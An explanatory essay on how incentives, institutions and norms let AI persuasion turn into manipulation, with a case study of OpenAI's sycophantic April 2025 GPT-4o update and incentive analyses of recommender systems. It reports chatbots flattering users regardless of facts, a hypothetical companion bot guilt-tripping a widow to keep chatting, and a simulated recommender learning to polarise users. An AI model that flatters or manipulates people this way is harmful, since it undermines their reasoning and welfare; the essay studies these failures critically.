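# Institutional and incentive conditions that let AI-enabled persuasion or manipulation cause harm

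## What manipulation is, and what lets it do harm

AI-enabled persuasion is influence on people's beliefs or actions through an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The system is usually a chatbot, a program that converses in ordinary language using a large language model trained on huge quantities of human writing. Much of this influence is harmless or welcome, as when people ask chatbots to talk them into exercising or to help them prepare for a hard conversation with a boss. But some of it is harmful. Criminals use generated messages to trick victims into sending money, and some users of companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have become emotionally dependent on them.

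How much harm an AI system does by persuading people depends on more than its skill at persuasion. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that AI systems in experiments are often at least as persuasive as people with no special expertise. It found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread outside the laboratory, or that it works better there than what humans write. Distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and people give up a belief less easily when being wrong would hurt them. Much also depends on the organisations that build and run the systems, and on what their users will tolerate.

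### Persuasion, rational persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as the umbrella term for influence on a belief or action that the person could, at least in theory, resist. A woman who talks her friend into going to the cinema has persuaded him, whatever tactics she used. A robber with a knife coerces rather than persuades his victim, because the threat leaves no real choice.

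Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A pharmacist does this when she shows a customer that the cheaper tablets contain the same drug. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken the person's own decision-making. A salesman manipulates when he warns that the last sofa will sell tonight, though he has thirty more in the warehouse. This is also deception, the kind of manipulation that plants a false belief, but manipulation doesn't require falsehood. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by telling her about real recent crashes.

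El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because most real conversations mix them. Their example is a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and, in the same session, shames the client about his body. Other cases are hard to classify even without such mixing. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to people give a smoker no new information, yet Carroll and colleagues observe that they do not clearly seem manipulative. Changing the default on an organ-donor form can greatly raise registrations through inertia alone, and many people approve of the change. Classification also depends on the audience. El-Sayed and colleagues do not count a flawless argument as rational persuasion if the listener cannot follow its technical language, and they see it as closer to manipulation in disguise.

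The same difficulty affects measurement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) aims to measure how well a model manipulates, but calls its measure "persuasive efficacy". When someone changes her mind after a long chat, the cause may be the honest parts of the conversation, the manipulative parts, or both.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's reasoning or autonomy from the way someone influences them, whatever they do afterward. Outcome harm is damage that follows from the changed belief or action, such as lost money or an injury.

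Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. Honest advice does no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm. For example, an adviser may give a parent good reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. According to Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation always does process harm. It also does outcome harm if it succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. The same influence can help one person and injure another, as when a chatbot persuades its users to count calories and one of them is already underweight.

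Most company policies target outcomes, for example by forbidding text that encourages self-harm. El-Sayed and colleagues argue for attention to the process of persuasion as well, because people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a given outcome is bad, and because outcomes have many causes that are hard to separate. Their argument is strongest before a launch, when a developer can inspect what a model writes but has no outcomes to examine.

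But the later experiments exposed a weakness in it. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated their belief on a question of public policy, finance or health, then discussed it with Google's model Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to push one side covertly. In one condition the researchers also told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. A control group read information cards instead. Afterwards everyone rated the belief again and chose whether to act on it, in one task with money. The researchers counted manipulative tactics (the model's propensity) separately from changes in belief and behaviour (its efficacy), and propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. Counting a model's tactics before launch therefore does not reliably show whether it will change what people believe or do. The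 studies also did not measure serious outcome harm, because no ethics board would let researchers inflict it.

### Manipulation that nobody designed

It is less clear what counts as manipulation by software than by a salesman, who knows what he is doing. Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation and found that they differ along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They found problems with all four.

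An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can trace such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which map the paths from a system's actions to its reward. An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, because the system may never discover the tactic during training. Intent distinguishes systematic influence from accidental influence. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system when its behaviour can be explained as planning towards some objective, which makes no claim about whether the system has a mind. Researchers have no agreed test for intent.

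Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking people does not settle how covert a system is, since they may misunderstand it, and the question itself can prompt a yes. Judging harm requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise. For a recommender system, the software that picks the next video or post, the comparison could be with a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Choosing any of these baselines involves a judgement about which changes in people are good.

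A definition that leaves out intent has the drawback of counting flukes as manipulation. Requiring a *human* intention would be worse, because it would exclude the cases that worry Carroll and colleagues most. A system can learn to manipulate by imitation, since language models are trained on text, such as novels and internet arguments, in which people manipulate one another. It can also learn to manipulate through feedback, since training a system to raise approval, clicks or watch time strengthens any behavior that raises them. A video recommender may steer viewers into a very long series because people who have already spent three hours on something tend to carry on. A chatbot may adopt a confident tone because human raters approve of confident answers, including wrong ones.

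Repeated product decisions can have the same effect without any such training goal. A company that repeatedly retrains its system and keeps the versions that earn more selects for profitable manipulation, even if no engineer notices it. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes the result as influence that no identifiable human intention explains. He adds that good aims don't prevent manipulation, since a system built to improve people's health may still bypass their reasoning. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers are still responsible.

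### Incentives, institutions and social norms

If manipulation can cause harm that nobody intends, looking for bad actors will miss much of it. The conditions to look for are incentives (what gets rewarded), institutions (who checks, and who can stop a launch) and social norms (which kinds of influence people accept).

Chatbot companies make money by selling subscriptions to individuals and contracts to businesses, and by charging software developers by use. OpenAI argues in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that subscriptions align its goals with its users', because people whom the product helps will keep paying. That is plausible for someone who uses ChatGPT to write reports. But a company that sells subscriptions earns money from whatever makes people renew, including dependence on the product.

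Adverts are the second source of income. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of adverts for users in the United States on the free and $8-a-month tiers. It promised that adverts would not influence answers and that the company does not optimise for time spent. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), adverts were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, and ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. *Claude is a space to think*, in which OpenAI's rival Anthropic explains why it keeps its chatbot Claude free of adverts, argues that even adverts kept separate from the answers reward a company for the time people spend and how often they return, when the most useful conversation might be a short one. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also flatters Anthropic's own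 product, since the company lives on subscriptions and business contracts.

Investment can also give AI companies a reason to seek more use. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about forty times what adverts earn at that August rate, but it remains far from profitable (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It was also raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). Investors who pay such a price are buying expected growth, so growth in users and use can matter to a company even when an extra hour of use earns it nothing.

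A company's financial incentives affect its model through what the company measures and rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers have the model respond to prompts, score each response using reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and their relative weights shape how the finished chatbot behaves. Some are proxy metrics, which are measurable stand-ins for a goal that is hard to measure. Outside training, OpenAI also tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness, although people also come back out of habit or loneliness.

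Before a full launch, companies usually run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares how the two groups behave. OpenAI runs its tests on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users are split fairly, such a test gives good evidence that the new version caused a difference, but it can't detect effects the company doesn't measure.

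Institutions matter at that point, especially who has the authority to stop a launch. In OpenAI's process as of spring 2025, safety tests could block a launch, but those tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Tests for deception were used more to track progress than to block launches. A company can therefore have a working process for blocking unsafe launches that doesn't cover manipulation.

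Social norms limit what a company can do without losing its users' goodwill. Anthropic notes that people expect sponsored results from a search engine and look past them, but tell a chatbot things they might tell a trusted adviser. A sales pitch that no one objects to in search results could look like a betrayal in a chatbot conversation. Members of a profession can also enforce norms by refusing to design or recommend a product.

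### A lonely user and a chatbot

A hypothetical company sells a companion chatbot for a monthly fee. Its model can write a moving plea not to leave because it learned from fiction, which has many of them. So far this is only a capability, and a novelist might find it useful.

The company trains the model further on users' ratings. People give more thumbs-up to warm goodbyes, and the warmest ones beg the user a little to stay. After some rounds of training, the begging is common, though nobody asked for it. A different incentive could have prevented this, such as a reward signal that penalized any pressure on a user who has said goodnight.

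The company then runs an A/B test, and 5 per cent more users return the next day with the new version than with the old one. The product team's bonuses depend on that figure. The new version might have lost if the company had instead asked people how much time they *wanted* to spend with the app next month, a question Carroll and colleagues suggest for social media. An employee who tries the new version reports that the goodbyes feel creepy, but no test covers them and she has no way to delay the launch. A rule requiring the company to stop the release after such a report, until someone had read a sample of conversations, could also have prevented the harm.

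Ruth, recently widowed, talks to the chatbot most evenings. When she types at eleven that she is going to bed, it replies that the night will be empty without her. She feels guilty and stays until one. Klenk's essay opens with a similar woman, who confides in a chatbot in a café as she would in an old friend. He explains that responsive language invites people to treat a program as someone with intentions. Research cited by El-Sayed and colleagues found that human-like appeals work especially well on people who are looking for social connection.

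The process harm is complete at that moment, because the message played on her guilt and gave her no good reason to stay. The outcome harm builds up over weeks, as she sleeps badly, turns down her sister's invitations and keeps paying the fee. A reminder to take a break, like the one OpenAI added to long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, might have prompted her to go to bed. But this company would have put the reminder through the same A/B test, where anything that lowers the return rate counts as a fault.

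A social norm could also have prevented the harm. Most people would be appalled by a paid carer who begged a widow every night not to hang up. If they felt the same about software, enough users might leave to lower the return rate, and the begging version would then fail the company's own test. But no friend or colleague reads Ruth's conversations, and she takes the plea as a sign of affection, so a norm that others hold firmly may never affect her.

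## A documented case: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI made several of the companion company's mistakes with a product that 500 million people used every week. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with, flatter or validate users regardless of the facts or their interests. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects worse examples. One user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the chatbot said it was proud of them for being honest.

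OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May. In November, the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues. Together, these three accounts let outsiders follow a launch decision almost step by step, which is rare.

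### Four checks, one with the power to block

OpenAI's engineers build an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them into one model. OpenAI says that in spring 2025 it then ran four kinds of checks on the combined model.

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions outside the product and score its mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. It treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness. Experienced model designers then talked to the new model at length, looking for faults that automated tests miss. Staff called these sessions "vibe checks". Next were the safety evaluations, the only check that could block a launch. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users.

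The April update did well on the offline evaluations, and the users in the A/B test liked it. The safety evaluations had no test for sycophancy. The only warning came from the vibe checks, in which some testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, a decision it described in its post-mortem as "the wrong call".

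### How a thumbs-up outweighed the restraint

OpenAI uses several reward signals to score each response in training, and the one it calls primary had been limiting sycophancy. For the April update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

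Some invented figures show how adding users' ratings could change what the model learns. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the ratings count for 30 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores 7.1 and the flattering one 6.9. At 40 per cent, the frank answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training makes flattery more likely. This happens even though the primary signal's scores are unchanged, because adding the ratings reduces that signal's share of the total.

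OpenAI did not disclose the actual weights in its post-mortem. It reported that the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have been enough to cause the fault. Testing each change separately could not have revealed a fault that appeared only when they were combined.

Schechner and colleagues trace the problem further back. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, OpenAI had long trained it on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. One person described the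 effect on daily use as a "wow" bump. Some employees warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them. On this account, the April update extended a method that had already succeeded with users.

### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The Decoder (2025) reported on 26 April that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had praised its intelligence and personality but admitted that it "glazes too much", meaning that it was too flattering. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

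OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the later post-mortem, OpenAI said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

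These were promises about OpenAI's internal procedure, so outsiders could not easily check them. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also asked who had authorised the release, which the post-mortem does not disclose.

### Where the accounts differ

The most important disagreement is about what testers said before the launch. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, because some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and prone to validating users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team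 set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

Both accounts could be literally true, since a Slack discussion is not a formal test result, and OpenAI concedes that its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But a complaint about over-the-top validation is about sycophancy, whatever the testers called it. If the newspaper's sources are right, OpenAI had enough warning but no rule requiring anyone to act on it.

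The accounts also describe the A/B test differently. The post-mortem lists usage patterns among the things such tests examine, but it reports only that users in this test seemed to like the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH's users were also more likely to come back daily. By then, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, considered the share of users who returned daily or weekly an important measure. He had started tracking use in early 2023, over the objections of colleagues who didn't see why it mattered. The newspaper also places the vibe check after the A/B test, which means HH had already won the test when Model Behavior objected to it.

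OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was GG, an update from late March that was also sycophantic, and OpenAI chose it because reverting to an even earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI has a reputation to protect, so the admissions in its post-mortem are more credible than the excuses. The newspapers relied heavily on anonymous employees recalling events months later, after lawsuits had begun. But Altman's public statement at the time supports their account of GG. He wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

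### Incentives, institutions and norms at OpenAI

OpenAI trained the model with a reward signal that favoured answers users liked, then ran an A/B test that measured whether users liked its answers. A model trained to please will tend to pass such a test, so good results were little help in judging whether the model had become too eager to please. The rate at which users returned each day had the same weakness, since flattery can raise it too.

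The institutional failure was that the people who noticed the model's sycophancy had no power to stop the launch, and the tests that could have stopped it did not measure sycophancy. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had one, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* he also asks what it would have shown. A bad score would have mattered only if it could delay the release.

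Georgetown Law points to a wider weakening of safety work at OpenAI. Ten days before the release, the company dropped "mass manipulation" from its framework for assessing risks before deployment. That category might well not have caught everyday flattery, so its removal is weak evidence of what caused this failure. A smaller episode is better evidence of who had influence. Safety researchers who had studied heavy users suggested nudging people to take breaks, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and the idea lapsed for months.

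In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI had already instructed them not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. This rule against sycophancy had little effect in April because no launch test measured whether the models followed it.

An earlier dispute at OpenAI had ended with more caution. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, outside developers could build products on the company's language model. One was Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distressed users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

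In memos and on Slack, employees argued about manipulation and dependence. Krueger and others thought letting Replika use the model was risky, while some colleagues believed adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

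So ignorance is a poor explanation for what happened in 2025. Part of the difference may be that caution in 2021 meant losing a customer, while in 2025 it would have meant holding back OpenAI's main product. This is an inference from two decisions, and the published account does not give the exact reason the Replika partnership ended.

The April episode has similar limits as evidence. It proves that a company with offline tests, expert reviewers and A/B tests can still release a manipulative model unintentionally. It can't establish which cause was decisive, because nobody has published a comparison with a version of HH trained without the extra signal. Nor can it establish how often this happens, because it is a single, unrepresentative case. The public knows about HH because its flattery was absurd, and a subtler change might have left no record. More documents may emerge, since 42 state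 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, as Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Eight states have since sued the company over ChatGPT's safety. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) describes their claims as allegations still before the courts.

### What users' complaints caught

Users began mocking the update right away, and by Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. Their complaints sped up the correction, and few outside bodies could have forced a change within a weekend.

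But users who believed the flattery had no reason to complain, so the complaints came from people who had seen through it. In March, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders received a series of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for such things as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

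Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of a pattern that ran through the spring and summer. Cases without a comparison group also cannot prove that the chatbot caused the crises. Still, they make it hard to believe that the rollback ended the danger, particularly as it returned hundreds of millions of people to GG. Users had complained about the fault when it was ridiculous, but not when it took a form they enjoyed.

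In August 2025 users complained of the opposite problem. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less agreeable and challenged delusional thinking. Many users found it cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI later set its retirement for 13 February 2026, when 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. Some of them objected that the newer model's safeguards discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the old one.

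The company also had commercial reasons to listen. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. According to Schechner and colleagues, OpenAI had also declared a Code Orange in the spring over the sycophancy crisis. In December Altman raised the alert to "code red" and asked for "better use of user signals", the kind of training data that had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI says it has adjusted training so that user feedback cannot become too powerful, and that it balances such feedback with expert review.

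The Decoder relays a less reassuring report from the news site The Information that engagement metrics took precedence in the later stages of training despite internal objections. This account is second-hand, but it fits the October memo. The pressure also continued, as ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

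### Whether a behaviour review has since blocked a launch

OpenAI did build some of the tests it had promised. When it made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, a claim that Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes. For an update that October it created new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.)

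The company does not appear to have announced any case in which such a test, or a tester's doubts, stopped a model update. It went ahead with two launches in 2026 despite worse scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports a lower score on emotional reliance, but the drop was not statistically significant, and trials with real users showed no increase in bad responses.

The August launch of GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case. OpenAI ran long simulated conversations in which an artificial user tried to draw out harmful replies, and measured the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's policies. On self-harm, the share fell from 96.7 per cent for the previous model to 90.1 per cent, so violations roughly tripled. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the decline was statistically significant, but again cites live trials that showed no increase in undesirable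 responses. It promises to investigate the discrepancy.

That decision can be reasonably defended. The simulations are deliberately difficult and do not represent ordinary use, and the new model still did better than the version in use in May, which scored 85.2 per cent. The live trials also checked for harmful responses, whereas the A/B test of April 2025 measured approval. Yet rare harms are hard to detect in a live trial, and OpenAI again gave more weight to good results from real users than to a warning from another test. The card's table of contents lists no test for sycophancy. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi criticises OpenAI's mental health tests more broadly, because they measure whether a reply broke the company's policy, not whether it helped or harmed the user.

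Rejected models may also leave no public trace, since a company can discard them without telling anyone. The closest known case of a blocked launch involves a feature rather than a model, an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT that Altman had announced in October 2025. OpenAI delayed it twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder reported that the company's council on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan and that the company's age checks were mistaking about 12 per cent of minors for adults. OpenAI now wants to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Because investors objected too, the case does not show whether reviewers at OpenAI could stop a launch that investors wanted.

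## Incentive analysis: what theory predicts

Incentive analysis means working out what earns an AI system reward, or a company money, and predicting behaviour from that. Analysts can use it to judge in advance whether other companies are likely to repeat a mistake made in one bad launch at OpenAI, which the launch alone cannot show. The method doesn't require leaked memos, but it does require correct assumptions about who gains from what, and those are often open to argument.

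### Incentives inside an AI system

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read a system's incentives from a diagram with three kinds of node, joined by arrows that run from cause to effect. A decision node represents what the system chooses, such as which post to show. Structure nodes represent facts about the world, such as the user's opinions. A utility node represents what the system is rewarded for in training, such as clicks.

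*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the concept that matters most for manipulation, the instrumental control incentive. A system has this incentive over something if it can change its reward by influencing that thing. Analysts look for possible targets by tracing the arrows in a causal diagram from the system's decision to its reward. If no path passes through the user's opinions, the system has no incentive of this kind to change them, whatever numerical values the model takes. If a path does pass through them, the incentive is possible but not certain.

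In one example, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. Posts can affect clicks directly, as the designers intend, or by changing the user's opinions, which then affect clicks. The system may therefore gain by changing those opinions, for instance with posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. The opinions the user held before opening the app also affect clicks, but they are not a target because no post can change what the user thought earlier.

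*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applies the method to a system that makes many recommendations in a row. In its example, two students click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because he saw his friends in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. An accurate diagram therefore needs a node for taste, which the system never observes directly. Each recommendation can change a user's taste, which affects later clicks.

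Whether this path matters depends on how far ahead the system is trained to optimise. Suppose a recommender shows a user two posts. If the first is balanced, it gets 1 point of engagement and doesn't change her taste, so the second also gets 1. If the first is sensational, it gets only 0.8, but it shifts her taste and the second gets 1.6. A system trained to maximise engagement with the next post picks the balanced one, by 1 to 0.8, while a system trained to maximise the total picks the sensational one, by 2.4 to 2. Designers often give later rewards less weight than immediate ones, but the second system still picks the sensational post if the second post's engagement counts for more than a third as much as the first's.

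Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learning algorithm would find such a strategy. They used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each choice by trial and error. In each session, the algorithm made 30 recommendations to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The researchers assumed, based on social media research, that posts from the opposing side harden a partisan's views. With left-leaning users, the algorithm used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they had become keener on. It did the reverse with right-leaning users. It did not use this strategy on the centrist user, because it had no way to polarise them.

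A cruder strategy, which sampled the sources at random and then stuck with the most popular one, earned similar rewards, but repeated training runs still produced the polarising strategy. The experiment is good evidence that an algorithm can learn to manipulate without being instructed to, but poor evidence of how often this happens on real platforms, because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulated users and included only three sources.

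Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by changing the reward. The system would earn points for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's *original* tastes. In the two-post example, the second post would then earn 1 whatever came first, so showing the balanced post first would score 2 in total, compared with 1.8 for the alternative. Kasirzadeh and Evans see a practical difficulty, which is that if someone develops an interest in politics on her own, the system will keep choosing posts to suit her old tastes. To avoid that, designers would have to separate the changes people make themselves from those the system caused, and nobody yet knows how to do this well.

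### What the diagrams leave out

A system may have an incentive and never act on it, so Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between tampering that a system could learn and tampering that it exploits. A system exploits tampering only if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not change people's tastes. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is. A path looks the same whether the system stands to gain 0.01 points or 10.

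Disagreement about the right diagram is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot by scoring each reply separately. In a diagram of that training, no path leads from a reply through the user's mood the next day to the reward, so the model has no incentive to make anyone dependent. But if the company then runs an A/B test and keeps the version that brings most people back, as the companion company did, its choice creates the missing path. An analyst who leaves the A/B test out of the diagram will therefore miss a strong incentive.

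The wider diagram is the better guide to harm, because users interact with the version that came through both training and selection. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite earlier work by Krueger and colleagues on a similar process, in which a developer trains a population of models and favours the more successful ones. But the wider diagram includes the company's choices as well as the AI system, which raises the question of why a company would select for return visits.

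### Rewarding what can be measured

Economists studied this problem in people long before chatbots existed. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute about whether to tie teachers' pay to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching whatever the tests missed, such as curiosity and clear writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed mathematically when the opponents are right.

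Their main example is a builder renovating a home. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. The builder enjoys his work up to a point, so for a fixed fee he will put in a reasonable amount of effort and divide it between speed and care as the owner asks. Once the owner adds a bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, and he shifts all his effort to speed. If a careless renovation is worthless, the best contract has no bonus. Earlier theories had explained weak bonuses by workers' dislike of risk, but this result holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

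In less extreme cases, some bonus is worthwhile. If risk plays no part, the best bonus equals the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an extra hour that a product team spends raising the return rate is worth $300 to the company, and an hour of checking for harm is worth $400. If the extra hour displaces half an hour of checking, the best bonus is $300 minus $200, or $100. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is minus $100, and the company would do better to discourage the work.

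A chatbot company can measure every day how many users return, but it may take months to learn whether they are better off. So a team whose bonus depends on the return rate will probably neglect users' welfare, even if everyone on the team cares about it. The problem is worse in training, because reinforcement learning adjusts a model only according to its score, whereas an employer can pay a flat wage and rely on people's pride in their work.

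Besides smaller bonuses, Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that employers use rules in place of rewards when performance is hard to measure. Employers can also assign tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that aren't to different people. Both ideas support a separate review team, on fixed pay, with the right to stop a launch. Dividing the work is harder when a single choice, such as how warmly a chatbot says goodbye, affects both how often users return and their welfare.

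The theory assumes that the employer wants both kinds of work done well. This is reasonable for a homeowner, who has to live with the result, but a company that loses nothing when its users are harmed has no reason to weaken the bonus.

### Engagement and what users want

Even a company that wants only to please its users can go wrong by measuring engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Refilling the bowl might have been right if it had held salad.

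They model a user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it. The reflective self knows what it wants from the visit and decides whether to open the app at all. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item there is a chance *q* that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a chance *p* that the impulsive self carries on regardless, and Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality of the content its "moreishness". The expected length of a visit, in items, is

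1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and its expected net benefit to the user is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each formula covers the time the user wanted to spend, and the second covers the time after that, when she gains nothing and loses *W* on every item. If the second formula is negative, she stays away. The results below use *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
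|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

An A/B test between the first two rows would show a 20 per cent rise in engagement, even though the user's benefit fell by 40 per cent. If the platform kept raising moreishness as long as visits got longer, it would stop at about 0.71, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. If it raised moreishness any further, she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who use a platform heavily and then suddenly delete their accounts.

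Visits can also lengthen because the content has become more valuable and holds the reflective self's interest for longer, in which case engagement and benefit rise together. The platform cannot tell from visit length alone whether longer visits are good or bad for users, so it needs other evidence, such as what users say when asked.

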